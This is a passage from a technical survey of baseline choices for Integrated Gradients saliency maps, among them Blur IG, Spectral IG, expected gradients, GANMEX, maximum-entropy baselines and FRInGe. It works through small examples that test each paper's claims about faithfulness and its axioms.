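Blur IG beat all three versions of IG on ImageNet. On the retinal images its lead in AUC was tiny, and all three versions of IG had a higher F1. These are also tests of plausibility. In one retinal image, IG from random noise highlighted a bright spot caused by the camera and Blur IG did not. Xu and colleagues count this in favour of Blur IG, but if the network did respond to the spot, Blur IG's map would be less faithful.

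The paper's best evidence about the network itself comes from a single photograph of an eggnog container. Blur IG highlighted the label, while IG and Grad-CAM highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the label as water jugs.

### Adding the strongest patterns first

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also build the photograph up from coarse to fine in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, but without blurring it. Their path can start from any baseline, and they normally use a black image.

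The method starts with the difference between the photograph and the baseline, which is a grid of numbers for each colour channel. A standard technique, singular value decomposition (SVD), splits each grid into layers. Each layer is a pattern down the rows (u_i) multiplied by a pattern across the columns (v_i) and by a strength (s_i). The layers are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the first k together approximate the grid with the smallest squared error that any k such layers can achieve.

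Spectral Integrated Gradients brings in the strong layers before the weak ones:

x(α) = x′ + Σ_i φ_i(α) × s_i u_i v_iᵀ.

The factor φ_i rises from 0 to 1 and controls how much of layer i is present. It starts to rise at α = (1 − ω)(1 − s_i/s_1) and reaches 1 once α has increased by ω. Kim and colleagues set ω to 0.4, so the strongest layer is added between α = 0 and 0.4, a layer half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest ones between 0.6 and 1. If ω is 1, all layers are added together and the method is the same as IG. With 200 steps, computing a map took 1.21 seconds, compared with 1.05 for IG.

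"Coarse to fine" is only approximate, since SVD ranks layers by strength, not sharpness, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose every row of an image is the seven-pixel row from before, so the image shows a vertical white bar. A single layer describes it completely, including its sharp edges. With a black baseline, the whole bar fades in at once and the map is identical to IG's. A diagonal bar needs many layers, so its edges sharpen gradually. In natural photographs, though, the strong layers tend to hold the broad structure.

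### What the spectral path keeps of IG

Unlike Guided IG's path, this path depends on the photograph and the baseline but not on the network. Spectral Integrated Gradients therefore satisfies linearity and implementation invariance, as well as completeness and dummy. Kim and colleagues also prove that if rotating an image by 90 degrees or mirroring it never changes the classifier's score, then rotating or mirroring both the photograph and the baseline rotates or mirrors the map in the same way.

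They also claim that the method preserves "IG's full axiomatic guarantees". That claim is too strong, as an image of three white pixels and one black pixel shows.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First layer only | 1.17 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Image (both layers) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the score is the product of the two top pixels, the symmetry axiom requires equal attributions, and IG gives each pixel 0.5. Spectral Integrated Gradients, with ω at 0.4, gives 0.28 to the top left pixel and 0.72 to the top right. Along this method's path, the bottom right pixel turns grey and then black again, so it can get attribution even though it matches the baseline, as can also happen on a blur path. The top left pixel becomes brighter than white, a value no photograph can contain.

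Kim and colleagues state that an optimal SVD approximation does not make the attributions faithful, so they test faithfulness with experiments. On their main metric, a map scores higher if the network's confidence rises quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are added first, and falls quickly when they are removed first. On ImageNet with ResNet18, Spectral Integrated Gradients scored 0.342, Blur IG 0.312 and IG 0.159. On photographs of pets, with the same type of network, Blur IG scored 0.546 and Spectral Integrated Gradients 0.521. Part of IG's deficit comes from its black baseline rather than its path, because IG scored much better in a separate test with a blurred baseline.

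The coarse-to-fine order does not fully explain the results either. When Kim and colleagues replaced SVD with other ways of splitting an image into coarse and fine parts, the average score over nine combinations of data and network fell from 0.405 to between 0.273 and 0.351. The score also depends on ω. On the pet photographs with ResNet18, it fell from 0.518 to 0.363 when ω rose from 0.5 to 0.6. Kim and colleagues attribute this drop to the path becoming too close to a straight line, but IG, which follows an exactly straight line, scored higher, at 0.379.

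## Averaged baselines: a mean image, or the mean of many maps

With a single baseline, whether blank or blurred, IG gives no attribution to pixels that match it. A common remedy is to average over several baselines. One way is to average the baseline images and run IG once from the mean image. Another is to run IG from each baseline and average the maps. These procedures are easy to confuse, but they usually give different attributions for a deep network.

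### Averaging images and averaging maps

For a linear classifier they agree. Suppose the score is F = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + c and there are K baselines, with b_ki as the value of number i in baseline k. The slope for number i is w_i everywhere, so IG from baseline k gives it w_i(x_i − b_ki). The average over all baselines is

(1/K) Σ_k w_i (x_i − b_ki) = w_i (x_i − m_i),

where m_i is the average of b_ki over the K baselines. The right side is the IG attribution from the mean image m, which proves that the maps are the same. The proof works because w_i is the same for every baseline and can move outside the sum. In a deep network, the average slope along a line depends on where the line starts, so this step fails.

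Averaging the baselines and averaging the maps give different results for the score x_1·x_2 with input (1, 1) and baselines (0, 1) and (1, 0). From (0, 1), only x_1 changes, so it gets the whole score of 1. From (1, 0), x_2 gets the whole score, so the mean of the two maps gives each variable 0.5. The mean image is (0.5, 0.5). On the line from there to the input, the slope in each variable averages 0.75 and each variable changes by 0.5, so each gets 0.375.

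| | Baseline score | x_1 | x_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map from (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Map from (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two maps | 0 (average) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Map from the mean image | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

By completeness, the averaged maps add up to the input's score minus the average of the baselines' scores, while a map from the mean image adds up to the input's score minus the mean image's score. Each baseline here lacks one of the two inputs and scores 0, but their mean image has half of each input and scores 0.25. A low average score for a set of baselines therefore does not guarantee a low score for their mean image.

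### Mean-image baselines

Averaging many photographs pixel by pixel removes most of their detail and leaves a smooth, low-contrast image. Averaging over positions as well leaves a single colour. For a network that subtracts the average training colour from its input, this is the zero baseline.

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, tested another version, a blank image in the photograph's own average colour. They measured how fast the network's output rose as they inserted the highest-ranked pixels first, and subtracted the corresponding area for deleting those pixels first, so higher counts as better. These are averages over 2,500 ImageNet photographs:

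| Method | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.371 | 0.504 | 0.253 |
| IG, photograph's average colour | 0.465 | 0.549 | 0.339 |
| Expected gradients, 3 baselines | 0.400 | 0.517 | 0.273 |

The average colour did best of the three on every network, although it needs only one baseline. It still has the usual drawback of a blank baseline. If a lemon fills most of the photograph, the average colour is close to the lemon's yellow.

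### Expected gradients

Expected gradients averages maps rather than images. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* introduced it as the average of IG over a distribution D of baselines, normally the training images:

EG_i(x) = E_{x′∼D} [ IG_i(x, x′) ].

E stands for the average over random draws of x′. Since IG is itself an average over α, substituting its formula gives a double expectation, where U(0, 1) means that α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

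EG_i(x) = E_{x′∼D, α∼U(0,1)} [ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i ].

This form makes it unnecessary to compute a full IG map for every baseline. A program can instead take the following steps:

1. Draw a training image x′ and a number α at random.
2. Blend the images to get the point a fraction α of the way from x′ to x, and compute the slopes there.
3. Multiply each slope by x_i − x′_i.
4. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

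The attributions add up to the image's score minus the average score over D. If a network gives a photograph's class a probability of 0.9 and D contains 1,000 equally common classes, the average is likely to be near 0.001 and the total near 0.9. With two equally common classes, the average is likely to be near 0.5 and the total only about 0.4.

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* states that expected gradients satisfies the same axioms as IG, including symmetry. But symmetry between two inputs holds only if swapping them leaves the baseline distribution unchanged. For the score x_1 + x_2 and the image (1, 1), if x_1 averages 0 in the training images and x_2 averages 0.5, the attributions are 1 and 0.5, even though swapping the inputs never changes the score. Photographs often have sky at the top and ground at the bottom, so pixels in different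 positions can easily have different averages.

The paper also compared expected gradients with IG in 18 tests on synthetic, non-image data with correlated inputs. Expected gradients did better in 17, though often only slightly (for example, 3.731 against 3.667). The paper reports a 0.00007 probability of this happening by chance, but that calculation treats the tests as 18 independent coin flips. Many of the tests are variants of one another, so it overstates the evidence.

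### One draw at a time

The main purpose of expected gradients was to train networks with a penalty on their attributions, for instance a penalty on large differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions. Full IG would require many gradient calculations for every image at every training step. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* uses as few as one draw per image per step and relies on the errors averaging out over many steps. Images in the same batch serve as baselines for one another, so the program loads no extra data.

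A single draw is much less suitable for explaining one prediction. In the example with x_1·x_2, a draw of (0, 1) gives all the credit to x_1, and a draw of (1, 0) gives it all to x_2. After n draws, x_1's attribution is the fraction of draws that were (0, 1), with a typical error of 0.5/√n. That is 0.05 after 100 draws and 0.025 after 400. The completeness check cannot detect this error, because the attributions sum to exactly 1 after every draw.

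Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, list five axioms that expected gradients fails with one draw, including completeness, linearity and implementation invariance. The last two fail only because the random draws differ, since two equivalent networks get the same map if both use the same x′ and α. In one test, they blurred the pixels with the lowest attributions first and measured how high the class logit stayed. On AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, IG with 128 gradient calculations scored 7.57, expected gradients with one draw scored 4.92, and a random ranking scored 3.68.

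More draws also helped in training. Hesse and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients would survive for ten years, with a penalty that encouraged the networks to rely on few inputs. Their own method removes the network's bias terms, so that IG from a zero baseline takes only one gradient calculation. Expected gradients needed about 32 draws per step to match this method, and did slightly better with more.

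It is less clear how many draws a map needs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 and found that the sum of the attributions approached the correct total more slowly for expected gradients than for IG. Hesse and colleagues report that both methods converged after about 128 gradient calculations. Akhtar and Jalwana found that three baselines with 50 steps each scored about the same as 150 baselines with one step each. Three photographs can hardly represent a whole training set, so this test may be too coarse to detect the difference.

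### What a missing pixel might have been

Expected gradients requires the user to choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single baseline. Each distribution implies a different assumption about what a missing pixel could have been. The proof for linear classifiers shows that only the average of the distribution affects their saliency maps. Pixel values in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Baselines | Assumption about a missing pixel | Attribution in a linear classifier |
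|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Any value is equally likely, whatever its neighbours are | w_i(x_i − 0.5) |
| Gaussian noise around the image | Its value is close to the actual one, with an independent error | 0 |
| Training images | Its value comes from the same position in another photograph | w_i(x_i − average of pixel i in training) |

With uniform-noise baselines, a mid-grey pixel gets an average attribution of 0 in a linear classifier, just as it does with a grey baseline. Averaging helps only when the network responds nonlinearly to a colour. Suppose the score for a single pixel is F = 1 − 4(x − 0.5)², which is 1 for mid-grey and 0 for black and white. With a mid-grey baseline, a mid-grey pixel gets 0. With uniform noise, the average baseline score is 2/3, so the pixel gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

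A single noise image matches the photograph by chance in places, and these matches show up as speckle in the map. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* measured speckle as the difference between neighbouring pixels of the map, at several levels of detail. On DenseNet121, maps from one noise baseline scored 1.62, compared with 1.52 from a zero baseline. Averaging maps from five noise baselines lowered the score to 1.52, and averaging 20 lowered it to 1.39. Going from one to 20 barely changed the results of a test that replaced the highest-ranked regions, so the extra baselines made the maps smoother but apparently not much better at finding the regions that matter to the network.

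Training images keep the natural relationships between neighbouring pixels, which noise destroys. But most of the images the network processes are blends of two photographs, in which a faint bus may overlap a faint dog. The Distill article acknowledges that these blends are outside the training distribution too.

### Gaussian noise and SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a photograph. Judging the maps by eye, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

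Expected gradients with Gaussian baselines has a similar formula. Let ε be the noise, so the baseline is x′ = x + ε. Then x − x′ = −ε, and the point a fraction α of the way to the photograph is

x′ + α(x − x′) = x + (1 − α)ε.

Substituting both into the double expectation gives

EG_i(x) = E [ −ε_i × ∂F(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂x_i ].

The Distill article derives this formula without the minus sign, which reverses every attribution but makes no difference to a map of absolute values. It compares the formula with a version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy image:

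SG_i(x) = E [ (x_i + ε_i) × ∂F(x + ε)/∂x_i ].

SmoothGrad multiplies the gradients by the noisy pixel values, while expected gradients multiplies them only by the noise with its sign reversed. SmoothGrad also computes every gradient at the noisy image, while expected gradients computes them at random points between the noisy image and the photograph.

The Distill article calls the methods quite similar, but the different multiplier has a large effect. In a linear classifier, SmoothGrad without any multiplication gives w_i, and the version above gives w_i x_i, the same as IG from a zero baseline. Expected gradients gives 0, because positive and negative noise cancel out. With a finite number of draws, a small random remainder is left, proportional to w_i, and rescaling the map can turn it into bright speckle. For a smooth score and weak noise with standard deviation σ, the attribution is approximately

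−(σ²/2) × ∂²F/∂x_i²,

so it depends on how the slope changes near the photograph rather than on the slope itself. Cutting the noise off at black and white, as the Distill article does, changes these results for very dark and very bright pixels.

There are competing explanations for why SmoothGrad maps look smooth. The Distill article suggests that independent noise breaks the relationship between neighbouring pixels, so the network can no longer use one pixel as a substitute for its neighbours. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that averaging removes rapid fluctuations in the slopes. Experiments with SmoothTaylor, which multiplies by the reversed noise but takes slopes only at the noisy image, fit the second explanation. With 100 noisy copies on DenseNet121, *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* measured speckle of 1.79 at a noise level of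 0.0001 and 1.23 at 0.5. The paper argues that very weak noise leaves most copies in a region where the network is linear, so those copies have the same slopes and there are no fluctuations to average out.

### Local Path Integration

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argue that drawing baselines from the whole training set, as expected gradients does, overestimates the importance of the background. Their evidence is a set of example maps, so it concerns how plausible the maps look rather than how faithful they are to the network. If a network uses the sea to recognise a whale, a faithful map should highlight the sea.

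They also give a theoretical argument. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of image space, and they want attributions to reflect the weights in the image's own region. Their example is a score that equals x_1 + 3x_2 when both inputs are at most 1, 3x_1 + x_2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a zero baseline, IG attributes 2.5 to x_1 and 3.5 to x_2 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). Yang and colleagues consider this misleading because the weights are 3 and 1 at both points. But two thirds of the line from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where x_2 has the larger weight, so 2.5 and 3.5 correctly describe how the score rose from 0 to 6.

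If the baseline is in the same linear region as the image, each attribution is the local slope times the difference from the baseline. This gives the desired weights but brings back the saturation problem, because an input gets zero attribution when the score is locally flat with respect to it.

Their method, Local Path Integration, looks for baselines that the network treats like the photograph:

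1. Run the network on all training images and record the logits.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the images into groups with similar logits. Yang and colleagues used nine groups for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34.
3. Divide each group into smaller clusters, and keep the image nearest the centre of each as its representative.
4. Find the group that the photograph's logits belong to. Draw baselines from its representatives, in proportion to the size of their clusters, and average the IG attributions, using one random α per baseline.

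ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so nine groups contain more than 130,000 each on average. Two images from such a group are very unlikely to share a linear region, so the theoretical argument has little bearing on the method in practice.

In tests on 50,000 ImageNet images, with 20 baselines per map, Local Path Integration beat expected gradients on both VGG-16 and ResNet-34. On VGG-16, it scored 0.487 against 0.443 for inserting the highest-ranked pixels first (higher is better) and 0.175 against 0.180 for deleting them first (lower is better). The differences on ResNet-34 were smaller, at 0.547 against 0.526 for insertion and 0.257 against 0.259 for deletion. The plain gradient had a much better deletion score on ResNet-34, 0.175, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that their method consistently outperformed all the others.

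Restricting the baselines also changes what the map explains. Suppose half of a network's score for "whale" comes from the animal's shape and half from the sea. Most training images show neither, so with baselines from the whole training set, each gets about half the credit. If the baselines are restricted to images of other sea animals, most of them also contain the sea, so the sea gets almost no credit even though the network relies on it as much as before.

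### Shapley Integrated Gradients

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, build their baselines from the photograph itself. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, aims to approximate the relative sizes of ordinary Shapley values:

1. Divide the photograph into patches and treat each patch as a player.
2. Choose a random coalition of patches. Make a baseline that shows the photograph inside those patches and a default value everywhere else.
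3. Compute IG from this baseline to the photograph.
4. Repeat with coalitions of different sizes, and average the maps.

Shapley's formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so with ten patches, baselines that keep 0, 1, 2 and up to 9 of them should each make up 10% of the draws. As printed, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues instead draws each size in proportion to the weight of a single coalition of that size. That weight is highest for the smallest and largest sizes, because they have the fewest possible coalitions. About 43% of the baselines would keep no patches, another 43% would keep nine, and only 0.3% would keep four.

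Even with equal weights for all sizes, the result is not the Shapley value. For the score x_1·x_2², with zero as the default value and (1, 1) as the input, the method gives 5/12 to x_1 and 7/12 to x_2, halfway between the IG values of 1/3 and 2/3 and the Shapley values of 1/2 each. The results differ because IG from a coalition divides the remaining score among all the missing players, while the Shapley value measures what one player adds to the coalition. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy.

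They tested the method in small mazes with 12 or 20 players, where they could compute the Shapley values exactly. Over ten runs, it ranked the players more accurately than IG with a random, zero or mean baseline. They then removed the highest-ranked pixels from 500 ImageNet photographs and recorded whether the network's prediction changed. On this test, the method only did about as well as the zero and mean baselines. The main evidence that it explains photographs better is therefore how its maps of faces and a bird look.

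### Filling in missing pixels from the visible ones

The composite images in Shapley calculations often look unnatural, because whatever fills the missing pixels ignores the visible ones. Conditional sampling avoids this. If a coalition S of pixels is visible, it fills in the rest with values that typically occur alongside them in the data. The value of the coalition is the average score over these completed images:

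v(S) = E [ F(X) | X_S = x_S ].

X is a random image from the data, and the condition is that its pixels in S match the photograph's. We then apply the Shapley formula to v as usual.

The drawback is that conditional sampling can violate the dummy axiom, as it did earlier with the score x_2², where an input got credit just for revealing the value of another. This can also happen with the handwritten digits from the Distill article, where a corner patch encodes the digit. Suppose a network uses only this patch and always gives the correct digit a probability of 1. If the patch and the pen strokes are the two players, the average probability for the correct digit is 0.1 when neither is visible. When only the strokes of a 7 are visible, conditional sampling fills the corner with the brightness for 7, so the probability is 1, the same as when only the patch is visible.

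| Missing part comes from | Neither visible | Only strokes visible | Only patch visible | Both visible | Strokes' share | Patch's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any image in the data | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Images that match the visible part | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Conditional sampling gives half the credit to strokes that the network never uses. Expected gradients always give these strokes zero credit, however strongly the pixels are correlated, because the slope for an unused pixel is 0 at every point on every line from a baseline to the image.

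The Distill article describes a wider debate about whether attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". The strokes do identify the digit, so the map from conditional sampling reasonably shows which parts of the image carry information. But it would mislead someone checking whether the network has learned to read handwriting.

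## Baselines fitted to the classifier or to a rival class

The baselines described so far represent missing information with an image a person would consider empty or with the average of a dataset. Other methods use the classifier to find the baseline. Some look for an image on which the network's output favours no class. Others use an image of a rival class, so the map explains why the network predicted one class rather than the other.

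*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) distinguishes between images that are uninformative for humans, for the data and for the model. A black image belongs to the first group and the average training image to the second, but either can still be informative for the model. Tan gives the example of a classifier that separates black images from white ones. Black is one of its two classes, so IG from a black baseline explains why an image is white rather than black.

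### Why a 0 and not a 6?

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) argue in *GANMEX* that explaining why a network chose one class instead of another is often more useful than explaining why it chose that class at all. Apples and oranges are both round, so roundness helps explain why a network answered "apple", but not why it answered "apple" instead of "orange".

Running IG on the difference between two classes' scores is one way to address the narrower question. Shih and colleagues consider this insufficient with a zero baseline, because the rival's probability stays close to 0 along the line, so subtracting it barely changes the map. That objection applies to probabilities, but logits can change a great deal along the line. Even with logits, a blank baseline still hides some of the evidence, as a three-pixel example shows.

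Suppose pixel 1 lies on a stroke that only a 0 has, pixel 2 on a stroke that only a 6 has, and pixel 3 on the left-hand curve that both share. The logits are

z_0 = x_1 − x_2 + x_3 and z_6 = −x_1 + x_2 + x_3.

A white-on-black 0 is then (1, 0, 1) and a 6 is (0, 1, 1). The table gives the IG attributions for the 0.

| Score | Baseline | Pixel 1 (only in 0) | Pixel 2 (only in 6) | Pixel 3 (shared) | Total |
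|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_0 | Black | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| z_0 − z_6 | Black | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| z_0 − z_6 | The 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Taking the difference removes the shared curve. But the absence of the 6's stroke is also a reason to read the image as a 0, and a black baseline gives that absence no attribution because those pixels are black in both the input and the baseline. With the 6 as the baseline, the missing stroke gets as much attribution as the visible one.

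### How GANMEX makes the rival image

Shih and colleagues want the baseline to be the closest realistic image that the classifier assigns to the rival class. If it did not have to be realistic, a few odd changes to the photograph might switch its class. The nearest training image of the rival class is realistic, but it can be far from the photograph.

GANMEX therefore generates a new image with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. A generator makes images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The procedure is as follows:

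1. Take the trained classifier and keep its weights fixed.
2. Give the generator an image x and a rival class c. It produces an altered image x̃.
3. Run the discriminator on x̃ to get D(x̃), the probability that the image is real, and run the classifier to get S_c(x̃), its probability for the rival class.
4. Adjust the generator to lower the loss below, and alternate this with training the discriminator.
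5. After training, use the generator to make a baseline for each new image, and run IG from there on the difference between the two classes' scores.

The generator's loss has four terms:

L = λ_1 log(1 − D(x̃)) − λ_2 log S_c(x̃) + λ_3 ‖x − G(x̃, c′)‖ + λ_4 ‖x − x̃‖.

The first term falls as the altered image becomes more realistic, and the second falls as the classifier's probability for the rival class rises. In the third, the generator G turns the altered image back into the original class c′, and the loss is lower if this recovers the photograph. The last term keeps the altered image close to the photograph. The weights λ balance the four terms.

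GANMEX adapts StarGAN, an existing system that normally learns its own class discriminator. Shih and colleagues replaced that discriminator with the classifier they wanted to explain, and added the last term. An experiment with coloured digits shows that without the last term, the generator could turn a red digit into a green one of another class, because turning green back into red satisfies the third term.

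For "why 0 and not 6?", the generator kept the C-shaped curve on the left, erased the top right corner and closed the lower loop. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the generator's baselines were on average 6.89 units from the original, while the nearest training image was on average 10.54 units away. On MNIST the two distances were almost equal. Training the generator on one GPU took about 5 hours for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR10.

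### GANMEX in tests

Shih and colleagues used five datasets: MNIST, CIFAR10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), photographs of apples and oranges, and BAM, a collection of images made by pasting objects onto scenes. The four BAM classes each paired an object (a pizza or a stop sign) with a scene (a bedroom or a bamboo forest). When two classes differ only in the object or only in the scene, the map should highlight the part that differs, so the correct answer is partly known. The table gives the average attribution size in the shared region divided by the average in the region that differs, so lower is better.

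| Method | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| IG, nearest training image of the rival class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Expected gradients, rival class only | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| IG, GANMEX baseline | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX did best in both cases, but when only the scene differed, pixels in the shared object still got slightly more attribution on average than pixels in the scene. The measure also depends directly on the generator, because IG assigns zero attribution to any pixel the generator leaves unchanged. A generator that altered only the object would therefore get a perfect ratio of 0 with almost any classifier, even one that also responds to the scene.

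Other measures gave mixed results. When Shih and colleagues inverted the 100 highest-ranked values in MNIST images, their measure of the fall in the score difference was 1.421 for GANMEX, 1.260 for expected gradients and 0.614 for a zero baseline. On CIFAR10, expected gradients did slightly better than GANMEX, 0.516 to 0.494. Expected gradients also did better on "faithfulness", which is based on the effect of changing one value at a time. They scored 0.407 to GANMEX's 0.280 on MNIST, and 0.548 to 0.270 on house numbers.

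Shih and colleagues also claim that GANMEX makes maps more sensitive to the network's weights. When they randomized the weights of an MNIST network layer by layer, IG maps from a zero baseline kept the shape of the digit, while the GANMEX baselines and maps both broke up. Baselines and maps from an ordinary GAN with its own class discriminator hardly changed. The evidence consists of example pictures, and it doesn't show how much of the change in the GANMEX maps comes from the slopes, since a new baseline would alter the map even if the slopes stayed the same.

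### What a contrastive map leaves out

A contrastive map leaves out evidence that the two classes share, such as the sea in the whale example. In the three-pixel example, removing the shared curve would lower z_0 by 1, but the curve gets no attribution when the baseline is a 6, even if the score is z_0 alone.

The sum of the attributions also has a different meaning. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", and the baseline has these the other way round. The cat probability minus the dog probability rises from −0.85 at the baseline to 0.85 at the photograph, so the attributions add up to 1.7, which is too large to be a share of any single probability.

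Each image also has one contrastive map per rival class, so a digit has nine and an ImageNet photograph has 999. Shih and colleagues leave open how to combine these maps into an explanation of one class against all the others, and how to train a good generator for many classes.

The map also depends on what the generator changes. If it turns a cat into a dog and also recolours the sofa, the sofa can get attribution. In photographs of house numbers, the digit being classified rarely reaches the left and right edges, so a good baseline should leave those edges unchanged. The GANMEX baselines usually changed them less than the nearest training image did, but Shih and colleagues also show cases with large changes. The baseline is therefore worth printing next to the map.

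### Baselines with maximum entropy

Tan's own proposal is a baseline that favours no class. It uses entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c.

With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, while equal probabilities have the maximum, 0.69. With 1,000 classes, the maximum is 6.9, when every class has a probability of 0.001. To find the baseline, a program starts from some image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the entropy of the classifier's output. It does this once per network and then uses the result as the baseline for every photograph and class.

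Tan first tested the idea on small artificial datasets in which only certain inputs determined the label. Among baselines with the same value for every input, those that gave the most accurate attributions were close to those with the highest entropy. On MNIST, where the correct attributions are unknown, Tan compared IG maps with a weighted blend of 17 attribution methods. For two networks, the uniform baseline whose maps agreed best with the blend was again near the entropy peak. For two others, whose peaks were far from zero, the best baseline shifted in the same direction as the peak but matched it less closely. Tan suggests that zero often works as a baseline because some networks' entropy happens to peak near it.

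The artificial data are the better evidence, because agreement with a blend that includes IG itself does little to show faithfulness. Tan also ran a deletion test, which replaced deleted pixels with the same optimised image and measured the rise in entropy. On a simple MNIST network, the maximum-entropy baseline scored 0.321 and the best of the standard baselines scored 0.274. On a CIFAR10 network, Gaussian noise scored higher than maximum entropy, 0.451 to 0.445.

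### Many images are neutral

Maximum entropy specifies the output but not the image. Suppose a two-class network has a logit difference of x_1 + x_2 − 1, so every image whose two pixels add up to 1 gets a probability of 0.5 for each class. For the image (1, 1), three of these neutral baselines give the following attributions:

| Baseline | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
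| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A real network leaves far more freedom in choosing a neutral image, because equal probabilities for 1,000 classes impose only 999 equations on the 150,528 numbers in ResNet50's input. If any neutral image exists, there are normally vast numbers of them, and the starting image and the program's settings determine which one the program finds.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, give a formula that seems to avoid this problem. They attribute predictions to concepts such as stripes, using a hidden layer of the network instead of its pixels. For the last layer of a two-class network and a maximum-entropy baseline, a concept's attribution is

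(v·w / ‖w‖)² × (p − 0.5),

where v is the direction that represents the concept, with length 1, w is the layer's weights and p is the probability. The baseline does not appear in the formula. However, the derivation works only if the line from the baseline to the input runs parallel to w, which makes the baseline the nearest neutral point. Other neutral points generally give different attributions. In the two-pixel example, the nearest neutral image is (0.5, 0.5). Choosing the nearest one is reasonable, but it is a further assumption about distance between images, which the entropy does not supply.

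### Fisher-Rao geometry

In the preprint *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) choose a neutral output instead of a neutral image. Their method, Fisher-Rao Integrated Gradients, gradually changes the photograph to move the network's output towards equal probabilities. The image at the end of this path is the baseline.

The method needs a way to measure distance between outputs. Fisher-Rao distance reflects how easily one could tell two distributions apart by drawing samples from them. To calculate it, take the square root of every probability. The squares of these roots add up to 1, so each distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The distance is twice the angle between two points,

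d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σ_c √(p_c q_c)),

and the shortest path is an arc along the sphere, like the shortest flight between two cities. With two classes, raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 covers a distance of 0.083, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 covers only 0.020.

Suppose a network gives one of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among the others. That class's probability is 0.36 halfway along the arc to equal probabilities, whereas it would be 0.45 halfway along a straight line.

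### The FRInGe algorithm

FRInGe works backwards from the photograph:

1. Compute the network's output for the photograph, and mark evenly spaced waypoints on the arc from there to equal probabilities. In the example above, the settings for ResNet-18 give 99 steps.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the mismatch between the current output and the next waypoint.
3. Find a change v to the pixels by solving (G + λI + γ_1 LᵀL) v = g + γ_2 LᵀL x.
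4. Subtract a multiple of v from the current image x. Limits on the estimated change in the output and on the change in the pixels keep the step short.
5. Multiply each pixel's change by the average of the class logit's slopes before and after the step, and add the result to that pixel's running total.
6. Repeat for every waypoint, then reverse the signs, because the path ran from the photograph to the baseline.

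In step 3, the matrix G measures how strongly each change to the pixels would affect the output under the Fisher-Rao metric. The term with λ discourages large changes to the pixels. The matrix L compares each pixel with its neighbours, so the terms with γ_1 and γ_2 favour smooth changes and smooth images.

Without the smoothing, the output can approach neutrality while the object remains visible. In one example, Martino and Tschiatschek followed the waypoints with the plain gradient alone. The entropy changed substantially, but the images still looked much like the original photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against this kind of baseline with their example of a microscope.

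The path may also end before the output becomes neutral. Without the limit on pixel changes, the entropy of ResNet-50's final output was on average 2.4 below the maximum, equivalent to about 88 equally likely classes instead of 1,000. The limit tends to widen this gap, although it makes the attributions add up more accurately. Even with the limit, their total was off by an average of 42% for ResNet-50, compared with 1% for ResNet-18.

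Equal class probabilities do not fix the sum of the attributions either, because FRInGe explains a logit. Probabilities are equal whenever all the logits are equal, whether they are all 0 or all 5. For a photograph with a logit of 12, the attributions would add up to 12 in the first case and 7 in the second.

### FRInGe in tests

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks, using 1,001 photographs. The table shows part of the results for ResNet-50. Insertion and deletion work as in the earlier tests, with replacement pixels taken from a blurred copy of the photograph. Magnitude-aligned insertion also checks whether confidence rises in step with the attributions of the restored pixels. Higher scores are better for both kinds of insertion, and lower scores are better for deletion.

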